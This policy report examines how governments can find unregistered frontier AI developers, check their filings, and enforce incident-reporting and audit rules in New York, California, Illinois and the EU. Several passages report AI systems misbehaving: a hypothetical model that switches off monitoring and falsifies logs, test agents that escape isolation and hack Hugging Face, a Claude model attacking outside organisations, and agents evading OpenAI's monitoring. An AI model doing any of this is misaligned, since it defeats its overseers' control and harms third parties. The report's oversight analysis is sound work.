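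These records seldom name the tenants, and a power bill doesn't show whether the electricity was used to train a model or run one. The records are most useful for locating data centres. Governments can then ask the operators about their customers.

### Cloud customers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know who pays them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that these companies could serve as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They found that cloud companies already collect most of the necessary information, largely for billing. The companies could probably use it to tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and to calculate how much compute the run used.

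That is the information needed to find a customer who has crossed a compute threshold without telling anyone, a check that Heim and colleagues list among the possible uses. But without access to the customer's code and data, a cloud company cannot tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but they say this needs more research.

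A know-your-customer check would attach a verified name to each account. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one of the more demanding versions, in which cloud companies would verify each customer's identity, record its planned AI project and confirm that it complies with safety rules. They would also log the customer's use of the chips and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone they had not verified. Inspectors would examine the cloud companies' records, logs and system settings. An unregistered developer would then find it difficult to rent enough chips for a frontier model.

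The law requires much less. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to set up written programmes to collect and verify the identities of foreign customers. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* had not taken effect by March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed.

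Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little to help find American developers, because it covered only foreign customers. This is probably the most important gap in cloud records for New York, since an American start-up can rent chips from an American cloud company without anyone having to report it. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the rule to domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale.

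The November 2026 rule revives part of the idea for a different purpose. Overseas data centres and chip exporters must now investigate their customers, including whether anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo owns or controls them. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in those places. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, either at one data centre or across several linked ones.

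This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is low enough to cover any Chinese company that rents chips abroad to train a frontier model. But the checks concern who controls the customer, so the rule gives a data centre no reason to ask whether a customer from London or Bangalore has registered its model anywhere.

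A bill that Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in Congress in June would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This would recreate the selection problem among cloud companies, because only the careful ones would report, and a developer with something to hide would rather be a customer of a careless one.

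Under any version of these rules, a developer could still divide its work among several cloud companies, for innocent reasons or otherwise, and look small to each of them. Someone would then have to combine the companies' records and work out which customers belong to the same owner.

The other weakness is that some of the largest developers own their data centres. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that such companies might monitor and record their own use, and Heim and colleagues agree that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. Extending the duty this way would give inspectors a record to ask for, but not an independent list, because the company keeping the record would be the one whose registration was in doubt.

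### How many flags would be right

Even with good records, officials would get many false alarms, because most large users of compute have nothing to register. Suppose 10 of 1,000 such users have trained a frontier model and failed to register it, and a screen flags 90% of these 10 and, by mistake, 5% of the other 990. It would flag 9 unregistered developers and about 50 other companies, perhaps film studios, drug companies and weather forecasters, so only about 15% of the flags would be right.

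That is enough to justify a letter asking what the company did with its chips, but not nearly enough to justify a search or a public accusation. Officials can easily make the flags more accurate by first removing everyone who had too little compute. If only 100 of the 1,000 could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, and the 10 unregistered developers are among them, the same screen flags 9 of the 10 and only 4 or 5 others, so about two-thirds of the flags are right.

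This shortcut would not work for the 10²³ FLOP threshold that McKernon and colleagues proposed for biological and other high-risk models. A thousand of the chips described earlier could reach it in about three days, so the shortcut would rule out hardly any large customers. The screen would have to rely on what the customer was training, which a cloud company can't see.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal things that billing records don't show, such as that managers knew about the duty to register and decided to ignore it. A tip also makes a weak flag much more reliable. Suppose officials are ten times as likely to receive a tip about an unregistered developer as about any other company. If an independent tip named a company flagged by the first screen above, the chance that the flag was right would rise from 15% to about 65%.

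Legal protection for such people is uneven. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the act. California's 2025 law on frontier models protects employees who report a breach or a catastrophic danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. An engineer who runs the training cluster is well placed to know how much compute a model used, but might not qualify and would then have to rely on the state's general employment law.

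Authorities cannot control when they receive a tip, and in a small team whose members trust each other, nobody may ever come forward. Some tips will also be wrong. A junior engineer who sees only one stage of training may misjudge how much training was done in total, and a dismissed employee may exaggerate. But if a developer has its own data centre and no public product, a whistleblower may be the only realistic way for the authorities to learn about the model.

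### Public releases and tests of provenance

Most developers want customers, so they announce their models. Researchers outside government already keep lists of these announcements. McKernon and colleagues relied on one, from the research group Epoch AI, to choose their thresholds. In 2024, the most compute-intensive model on that list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at around 10²⁵ FLOP.

A registry office could compare such a list with its own entries every week at almost no cost. This would catch an established company that forgot to file, or a newcomer that quickly became successful. However, the list's compute figures are estimates that depend on what developers disclose, and McKernon and colleagues could not find the number of active parameters for some of the models they examined. No law requires developers to help with such lists, though New York's requirement that developers publish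 a report on each frontier model will provide some material. A model that a company uses only internally would not appear on the list.

Governments can also search sites that host open-weight models, but these sites contain huge numbers of modified copies. A company may say that its model is only a modified version of another developer's, and that it therefore used little compute of its own. Or it may present a modified copy as its own creation. Researchers have developed statistical tests to check such claims.

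*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares the outputs of two models. The test identifies one model as derived from the other if their outputs are more alike than expected for unrelated models. It can miss a derived model that a developer has heavily modified, and it can falsely match models that two companies developed independently but that behave alike. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false matches, and sampling more outputs reduces missed ones, but neither eliminates errors, because resemblance is an imperfect sign of descent.

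*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for identifying a model's relatives when there may be several. The method produces a set of likely relatives, designed to include all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. In an experiment with 50 candidates, two of which were true relatives, the set contained both in 96% of cases, against a target of 95%. The sets contained 2.1 models on average, so most had no false relatives.

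This is impressive, but searching a hosting site is harder than choosing among 50 candidates. If officials compared one registered model with 10,000 unrelated ones, a test with a false-match rate of 1% would produce about 100 false matches. The tests are more useful when there is already a dispute about a particular model. They also don't measure how much compute anyone used, so officials who prove that two models are related know whom to ask about the original training run but still need to get the compute figure from them.

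### Checking the figures in an entry

The obvious figure to check in a developer's filing is compute, because so many duties depend on it. Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and files nothing in New York because that figure is below the state's threshold. Its cloud company's invoices show that it rented 100,000 of the chips described earlier for 40 days.

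At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer's figure would be correct if the chips had averaged only 26%. That is low but possible, especially if some chips broke down or the developer spent part of the time on small experiments and abandoned runs that did not contribute to the final model. At 30% to 50% of peak speed, the total would be between 1.0 × 10²⁶ and 1.7 × 10²⁶.

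Even an outsider with perfect information about chips and dates can therefore be off by about a quarter in either direction. That is too imprecise to enforce the 10% margin in the 2024 design, so an assessor would need the developer's own training logs. The invoices are enough to justify asking for those logs, if the authority has the legal power to demand them.

Officials can also check whether the figures in an entry are consistent with each other. The usual formula, six operations per active parameter per training token, should roughly match the compute reported for the original training run. But the 2024 design allows errors of 10% on parameters, 5% on tokens and 10% on compute. For a model that uses all its parameters at once, these can together produce a gap of about 28% between the calculated and reported compute, even if the developer followed the rules.

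A larger gap means something is wrong if the calculated compute is higher than the reported compute. If the reported compute is higher, the gap may just come from reinforcement learning or other later training, which the formula leaves out. A dishonest developer can make up three figures that agree with one another, so this check mostly catches careless developers.

### Repeating the developer's tests

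To check reported test results, a government has to run the tests again. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 20% of 200 hacking tasks, and government testers get 35% on the same tasks. If each attempt is independent, luck would rarely produce a gap that large. But the gap could easily arise because the testers wrote better instructions, gave the model more time or let it use more software. That would show that the developer had tested its model badly, not that it had lied about the result.

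To show that the result was false, the testers would need the same version of the model and the same settings. McKernon and colleagues would ask developers to describe their methods and, where possible, to provide the result for each task. Testers could then check whether the model can do tasks it supposedly failed, which makes fraud much easier to spot.

The testers also need access to the model. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, a federal order in June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before their release. Because the order only makes a request, a developer that had filed false results would probably refuse. Chip Dispatch reports that New York's planned research centre will be at SUNY Binghamton, with $55 million of backing. The centre could test any model on public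 sale, but perhaps not the version the developer uses internally.

### Comparing one document with another

The easiest check is to compare the registry entry with what the developer has told other people. A technical paper might report more training tokens than the entry does, or an announcement might show that a model went on sale two months before its stated release date. A company may understate its computing power to the registry to stay below a threshold, yet advertise the size of its computing clusters to impress investors. A contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, but the developer will have to explain it.

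Other regulators' files are more useful, because lying in them can also be an offence. If a company tells EU regulators that it used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and tells New York that it has no frontier model, at least one of those statements is false. New York currently has no routine way to notice the contradiction. Outsiders could do little to check the incident reports that developers send to the state, because, as Bot Mutiny notes, these are exempt from its public records law.

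In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This may be easier to arrange than a new system because New York's registry belongs to its financial regulator. The proposal is about safety reports, but the same platform could carry a list of who has filed what. If California and New York each had an incomplete list of developers, they could at least compare lists to find companies that appeared on only one.

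### Foreign and open-weight models

Nearly all of these methods work best on a company that buys chips, rents data centres and hires staff in the country that runs the registry. A foreign developer may do none of this there. If it uses chips made in its home country, even the United States has few records to consult, because the new US rule covers foreign data centres based on their use of American technology.

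Officials usually first learn of an unregistered model when it appears on the market. If the developer offers it only through a website, officials can try it out and run provenance tests, but they can't see how many parameters it has. Business customers might report the developer if they had a duty to check that their suppliers were registered. Before treating the developer as unregistered, officials also have to establish that it was required to register. A company with no users or operations in New York, for instance, may not have to register there.

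Foreign registries could fill some of the gaps. McKernon and colleagues recommend that countries design their registries to work together, and suggest that one country might recognise a registration made in another. Officials would then have a name and address for a developer they had never dealt with. However, they would depend on the other country to check its entries well, and they would get the least help with developers in countries that have poor relations with their own.

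Officials can check a good deal about an open-weight model without anybody's permission, because they can download it, count the parameters and run whatever tests they like. McKernon and colleagues mention, as one argument for open models, that access to the weights helps a regulator confirm compliance.

However, officials can't tell from the weights how much compute was used to train them. Suppose a file contains 400 billion parameters, all of them active. Training the model would have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP if the developer used more than about 42 trillion tokens. The largest training set that McKernon and colleagues could find in 2024 was 16 trillion tokens, but developers have been using more data every year. If the developer says it used 30 trillion tokens, which would put the model at 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, officials can't disprove that by examining the file. They could look at how capable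 the model is, but improvements in training methods make capability an unreliable guide to compute.

Officials must also work out whose model it is. The account that uploaded a file may belong to someone who only copied it, and anyone can publish weights under a false name. A provenance test may connect the model to a known developer, but that developer may have released the original lawfully and not know who modified it. If the test finds no related models, officials will have a complete copy of the model but no developer to contact.

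## Using registry entries to find breaches of AI safety rules

Once officials know who a developer is and have some confidence in its entry, they can use the entry to see which safety rules apply and check whether the developer follows them. By filing in New York as a large frontier developer, a company effectively admits that it earned more than $500 million in the preceding year and has at least begun to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would then struggle to deny either fact in court.

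The company then has four other main duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a frontier model, send summaries of the risks from its internal use of such models to the state, and report serious incidents. An official can check which of these documents are missing.

A missing document justifies writing to the company, but it doesn't prove a breach. The company may have included its release report in a system card (the long technical document that many developers publish with a new model), which the act allows. Or it may have released a version that needed no report, because the duty covers only new models and "substantially modified" ones. Each large developer's framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the official has to read the framework first. If the company has no good answer, the attorney general can take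 it to court, but only the court can decide whether the company broke the law.

### The duties in four jurisdictions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern for American states. New York copied most of it, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Illinois will also have a registry of developers, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists disclosure statements among the new law's requirements. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, large frontier developers must file these statements from 1 January 2027 but don't need a framework until a year later, so an official who assumed that every duty begins with registration would wrongly treat a missing framework as a breach.

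The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers they must address.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement by the company | Disclosure statement by the company | Notification of each model that meets the compute condition |
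| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review every year | Same, from 1 January 2027 | Same, from 1 January 2028 | Assess and reduce systemic risk |
| Report at release | Publish before or at release | Same | Same, with risk summaries that a computer can read | Keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of the training data |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule that the agency accepts | No separate duty |
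| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred | Same as New York, but to two authorities | Without undue delay |
| Incidents that put lives in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | No separate deadline in the act |

In California, Illinois and New York, smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report at release and report incidents, but only large ones need a framework and summaries. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident in either state would break the law without risking a fine under it.

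### From registration to a missed incident report

Suppose a company called Calder, with offices in Manhattan, passes $500 million in revenue for the first time in 2026. It files a disclosure statement with New York in late December. On 4 January, an official checks Calder's website and finds no safety framework. The official emails the contact in Calder's registry entry, and Calder publishes a framework that week. Without the registry, the official might not have known that the law covered Calder.

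The office should have received Calder's first summary of internal risks by early April. It can discover that nothing has arrived by comparing its inbox with its list of registered companies. However, the law requires a summary of "any assessment", so Calder may reply that it hasn't made one. The official would then check Calder's framework, which must explain how the company assesses the risks of using its own models. If the framework commits Calder to an assessment every quarter, Calder has either withheld a summary or broken its framework. If it commits Calder only to assessments "as appropriate", there may be no breach.

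Calder releases a new model on 3 May and publishes the required report on 10 May, a week late. Calder's entry doesn't show the delay, because New York's entries don't list models. The official learns of the release from the news and compares the dates. A computer could compare them using the model registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed, if Calder had registered the model. If Calder had sold the model only to a few business customers under confidentiality agreements, New York might never notice the breach.

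At nine in the morning on Tuesday 8 June, Calder's security team finds that a copy of the model doing routine programming for the company switched off a monitoring program and has been falsifying its logs to hide this. The team agrees that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Calder therefore has until nine on Friday morning to report to New York and Illinois, and until 23 June to report to California. Its lawyers study the matter for almost two weeks and report to California on 21 June, before the deadline, but forget to report to New York and Illinois.

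New York's registry cannot show that a company has failed to report an incident. A company that is hiding an incident looks the same to the office as one that has had none, because neither has sent a report. The office may hear about the incident from an employee, another state or a member of the public. New York must give the public a way to report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

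Once the office has heard about an incident, it can use the registry entry again to see whom to ask. The act does not expressly require Calder to answer, so the state may need investigative powers from other laws to get the company's internal messages. Those messages would show when staff had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, which is when the 72 hours begin.

Calder might also argue that the falsified logs were not serious enough to report. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its report to California, because the two states define a reportable incident in the same words.

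### What companies have to report

The laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The only other case is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

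In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some AI agents could hack with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but, as Narayan describes it, they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, the best-known site for hosting open-weight models. Most of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released.

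It is doubtful whether the RAISE Act, had it been in force, would have required OpenAI to report this, one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the remaining ground for reporting would be deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but finding a hidden channel is not obviously the same as deceiving anyone. OpenAI could also argue that the test was designed to elicit hacking, though a prosecutor could reply that it wasn't designed to elicit an escape. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would be a sensible first step.

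### Missing documents and poor safety work

A clerk with a list of registered companies could check every company's website for a framework in an afternoon. New York requires a framework to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, outside assessors and the risks of internal use, and the clerk could also check whether each framework covers them.

Judging the safety work itself is much harder. Suppose Calder promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make a virus more dangerous, and to delay any model that gives "significant" help. Calder then states in its release report that its model's help was not significant. To dispute this, the state would need biologists who could judge the model's answers and engineers who could tell whether Calder had tested it properly. They would also need more than the published report, because Calder may redact trade secrets and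 security details. Calder must keep the redacted material for five years, so investigators can at least ask for it later.

Even if the experts decide that the testing was poor, Calder may have broken no rule, because the law requires it to follow its own framework and it ran the test it promised. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising little. New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's, since it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If Calder's managers knew that the test was too weak and published a reassuring result anyway, the attorney general would have a much better case than if they had only tested badly.

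AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules could. The argument is fair, but under this approach officials will, at least for now, be checking companies against standards the companies wrote themselves.

Companies can also change those standards. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. An investigator looking into a May release needs the framework that applied then, which may no longer be online by autumn. The RAISE Act lets New York's office consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. If the office required this and stored each version with its date beside the company's entry, the registry would provide noticeably better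 evidence at almost no cost.

Experts are scarce. At the EU's AI Office, 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and their co-writer Michael Chen has since joined the state's emergency office. Illinois will rely partly on outside auditors, whom large developers must hire every year. It is the first state to require this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

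### The investigations so far

The first serious test of these laws is under way in Europe. It concerns both the attack on Hugging Face and a Claude model that, according to Anthropic, reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

The AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By early September it had asked several developers of advanced models for information about security, safety and copyright, without naming them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these documents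 insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters also carried the story. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was still assessing the replies.

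The European Commission is still at the stage of asking questions. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request information before it opens formal proceedings. If it opens them and reaches preliminary findings against a company, the company can see the documents behind those findings, except any confidential parts, and has at least 21 days to reply in writing. Only then can the Commission decide on a fine. It can also close the case if it finds no grounds for one.

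The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly" does not apply to such work. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as having entered service because it escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the Commission would not police testing but argued that the act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

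The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape. Stanciuc reports that the incidents might also be treated as failures to assess risk properly during internal research, but the same exemption would apply if the model was not yet on the market. For OpenAI's unreleased research model, Scannell's reading seems closer to the text of the law and the official's closer to its purpose. If some of the other agents were copies of models already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for them.

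New York's law would avoid this argument, because it expressly covers developing a frontier model and using it internally. A framework must even address the risk that a model will evade the developer's oversight. New York has clear authority over testing, where the EU's is uncertain, but it defines incidents narrowly and imposes narrower duties than the EU.

Both companies disclosed these incidents themselves, and the EU's list of models played no visible part in uncovering them. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

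Most of the visible legal action in the United States has relied on other laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies in October. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The nonprofit could not have sued for a penalty under SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can do that.

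Much of SB 53's enforcement is hidden from the public because incident reports and employees' complaints are exempt from California's public records law. By 1 January 2027 or soon after, the emergency office must publish its first yearly figures on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Both will publish anonymous totals that do not identify the companies.

### Who has the information

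New York's registration office receives the companies' confidential filings, but the attorney general brings most of the cases. The office has to "consider" passing on incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, and may decide not to. The attorney general's staff could therefore investigate Calder without knowing what it had told the office. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. Banks and insurers already have to tell the department about cyberattacks within 72 hours, so its staff know how companies argue about when the 72 hours began.

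In California, filings go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general again brings the cases. Without a registry, the office has no official list of the companies that should send it summaries. It could use New York's list, which will be public, because the two states define a large frontier developer in the same way. That list would be a good start, though it would omit any company that does no frontier AI work in New York.

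Illinois requires developers to report incidents to both its emergency agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), so neither office has to wait for the other to forward a report. Developers send their summaries of internal risk only to the emergency agency.

New York would not learn from any of this about the report that Calder sent to California. Narayan proposes that states exchange safety reports through a platform their financial regulators already use, which would help in this kind of case. If the two states could see each other's reports, an official in New York would notice within days that Calder had reported only to California.

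The laws make it easier for New York to send information to other states than to receive it from them. New York's office may send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include other states. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own agencies. The engrossed Illinois text has a similar list. New York could therefore start sharing without new legislation, as Narayan says, but it might get little back until the other states changed their laws.

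Confidentiality may also be a problem. California's public records exemption covers incident reports that developers submit to its emergency office under SB 53, but it may not cover reports that developers submit to New York and New York then forwards. Companies would have reason to object to sharing until this was settled. The states could begin by exchanging only the company's name and the report's date, which would be enough to reveal a missing report.

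### What a federal reporting law would add

A federal law could create a single place to report. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states but lets officials adjust it by rule. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents, and an under secretary in the Commerce Department would evaluate the reports. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers.

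State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports. This would help states without a frontier AI law, which currently have no right to such reports. It would also help New York's attorney general, who could get them without waiting for the registration office.

The states have already prepared for a federal system. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's office can approve federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer could then follow those rules instead, as long as it sent New York a copy of each report at the same time. California's law has a similar provision. The engrossed Illinois text does too, but only for federal rules that require comparable independent audits. If all three states had accepted the federal rules, Calder's lawyers would have had one deadline instead of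 two, and New York would have received its copy on the same day as the federal government.

The bill would do less about a company that chooses not to report. An attorney general who opted in would see only the reports that companies sent, and would still need a whistleblower, a victim or an auditor to learn about anything they left out. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to start again in the next one.

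## Ordering audits and pauses for registered models

A registry lets officials know which company to contact, but they can make that company open its files to an auditor, or keep a model off the market, only if another law gives them the power, and few laws do. New York's RAISE Act gives the state neither power. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, but the state can't halt a model. The EU can evaluate models and restrict their sale. The US federal government has no general power to do either, though in June 2026 it used export rules to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both offline.

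### Choosing whom to audit

The simplest approach is to audit every developer above a set threshold. Illinois has chosen this approach for large frontier developers, using the same definition as New York. So few companies worldwide meet that definition that the state doesn't have to choose which to audit, and officials can use the registry to see whose audit is missing. New York City has no such list of the employers covered by its law on auditing hiring algorithms, and few employers there have published an audit.

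The choice of what to audit matters more when auditors examine individual models, because a thorough examination can take weeks and one developer may have dozens of versions in use. Suppose a registry lists 60 models and the authority has enough experts to examine six a year. If it picks them at random, each model has a 10% chance of being examined in any year, and a model with a fault that lasts two years has a 19% chance of being examined during that time.

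The authority could find more faults by ranking the models by risk than by choosing them at random. Using registry entries like those McKernon and colleagues proposed, it might start with models trained on biological data, models with far more compute than their predecessors, and models whose developers reported no tests for dangerous abilities. If half of all faults were in the ten riskiest models, examining six of those ten would cover about 30% of the faults, compared with 10% for six models chosen at random.

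But developers supply this information, and a developer that knew how the ranking worked could fill in its forms to stay near the bottom. Keeping one or two of the six places for a random draw makes doing so less worthwhile. It also gives officials a rough idea of how often the models they consider safe have problems.

New York and Illinois register companies rather than models, so their officials would have to ask each company for a list of its models before they could rank the models. The European Commission is better placed because it keeps a list of models with systemic risk and can request the documentation for each.

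Events should also trigger some audits. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure prompt an extra examination. A registry can save time in finding the people to examine, though it does little to help detect the event.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting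 people who understand frontier model safety.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

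The audit covers only one section of the act, which deals with frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents is in another section, so an auditor who found an unreported incident might not have to mention it unless the company had promised in its framework to report incidents. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good.

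Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with redactions and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Officials enforcing the law may therefore have only the company's redacted copy. They could probably obtain the full report in a lawsuit, because the developer has to keep it, but they would first need grounds to sue.

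The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company that hires its auditor in December 2028 might not publish its audit report until well into 2029, and officials comparing reports with the registry couldn't call it late.

### What an auditor has to see

Calder, the fictional developer described earlier, promised to test whether each new model could help someone make viruses more dangerous. To check whether it kept that promise, an auditor needs the test questions, the model's full answers, the grades, the version of the framework that applied at the time, and the messages in which staff decided to go ahead.

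To judge whether the test was good enough, the auditor would also need to use the model itself, preferably without the safeguards that customers meet, because those can hide an ability that a determined user might bring out. ARI notes that testing models and inspecting companies catch different failures. Examiners who test a model may find that it crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while those who inspect the company may find that it never ran the tests.

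Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to allow such access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of its employees. It likened them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

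With this kind of access, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that an agent could avoid the monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. A registry entry could not have revealed this gap, and a published safety framework probably wouldn't have either.

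The redactions can be substantial, however. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from the public and competitors, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator. Under a compulsory audit, the authority could receive the full report and the public a redacted version, whereas Illinois's law gives both the redacted version.

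The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A developer that has invited assessors in voluntarily helps decide what they look at and can presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

### Audits in federal bills and in the EU

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026, and its audits would have gone further than Illinois's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license private auditors. The auditors would check whether a large developer follows its framework and also whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CAISI and any state attorney general who asked would receive the auditors'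 reports, and the auditors could refer violations to them.

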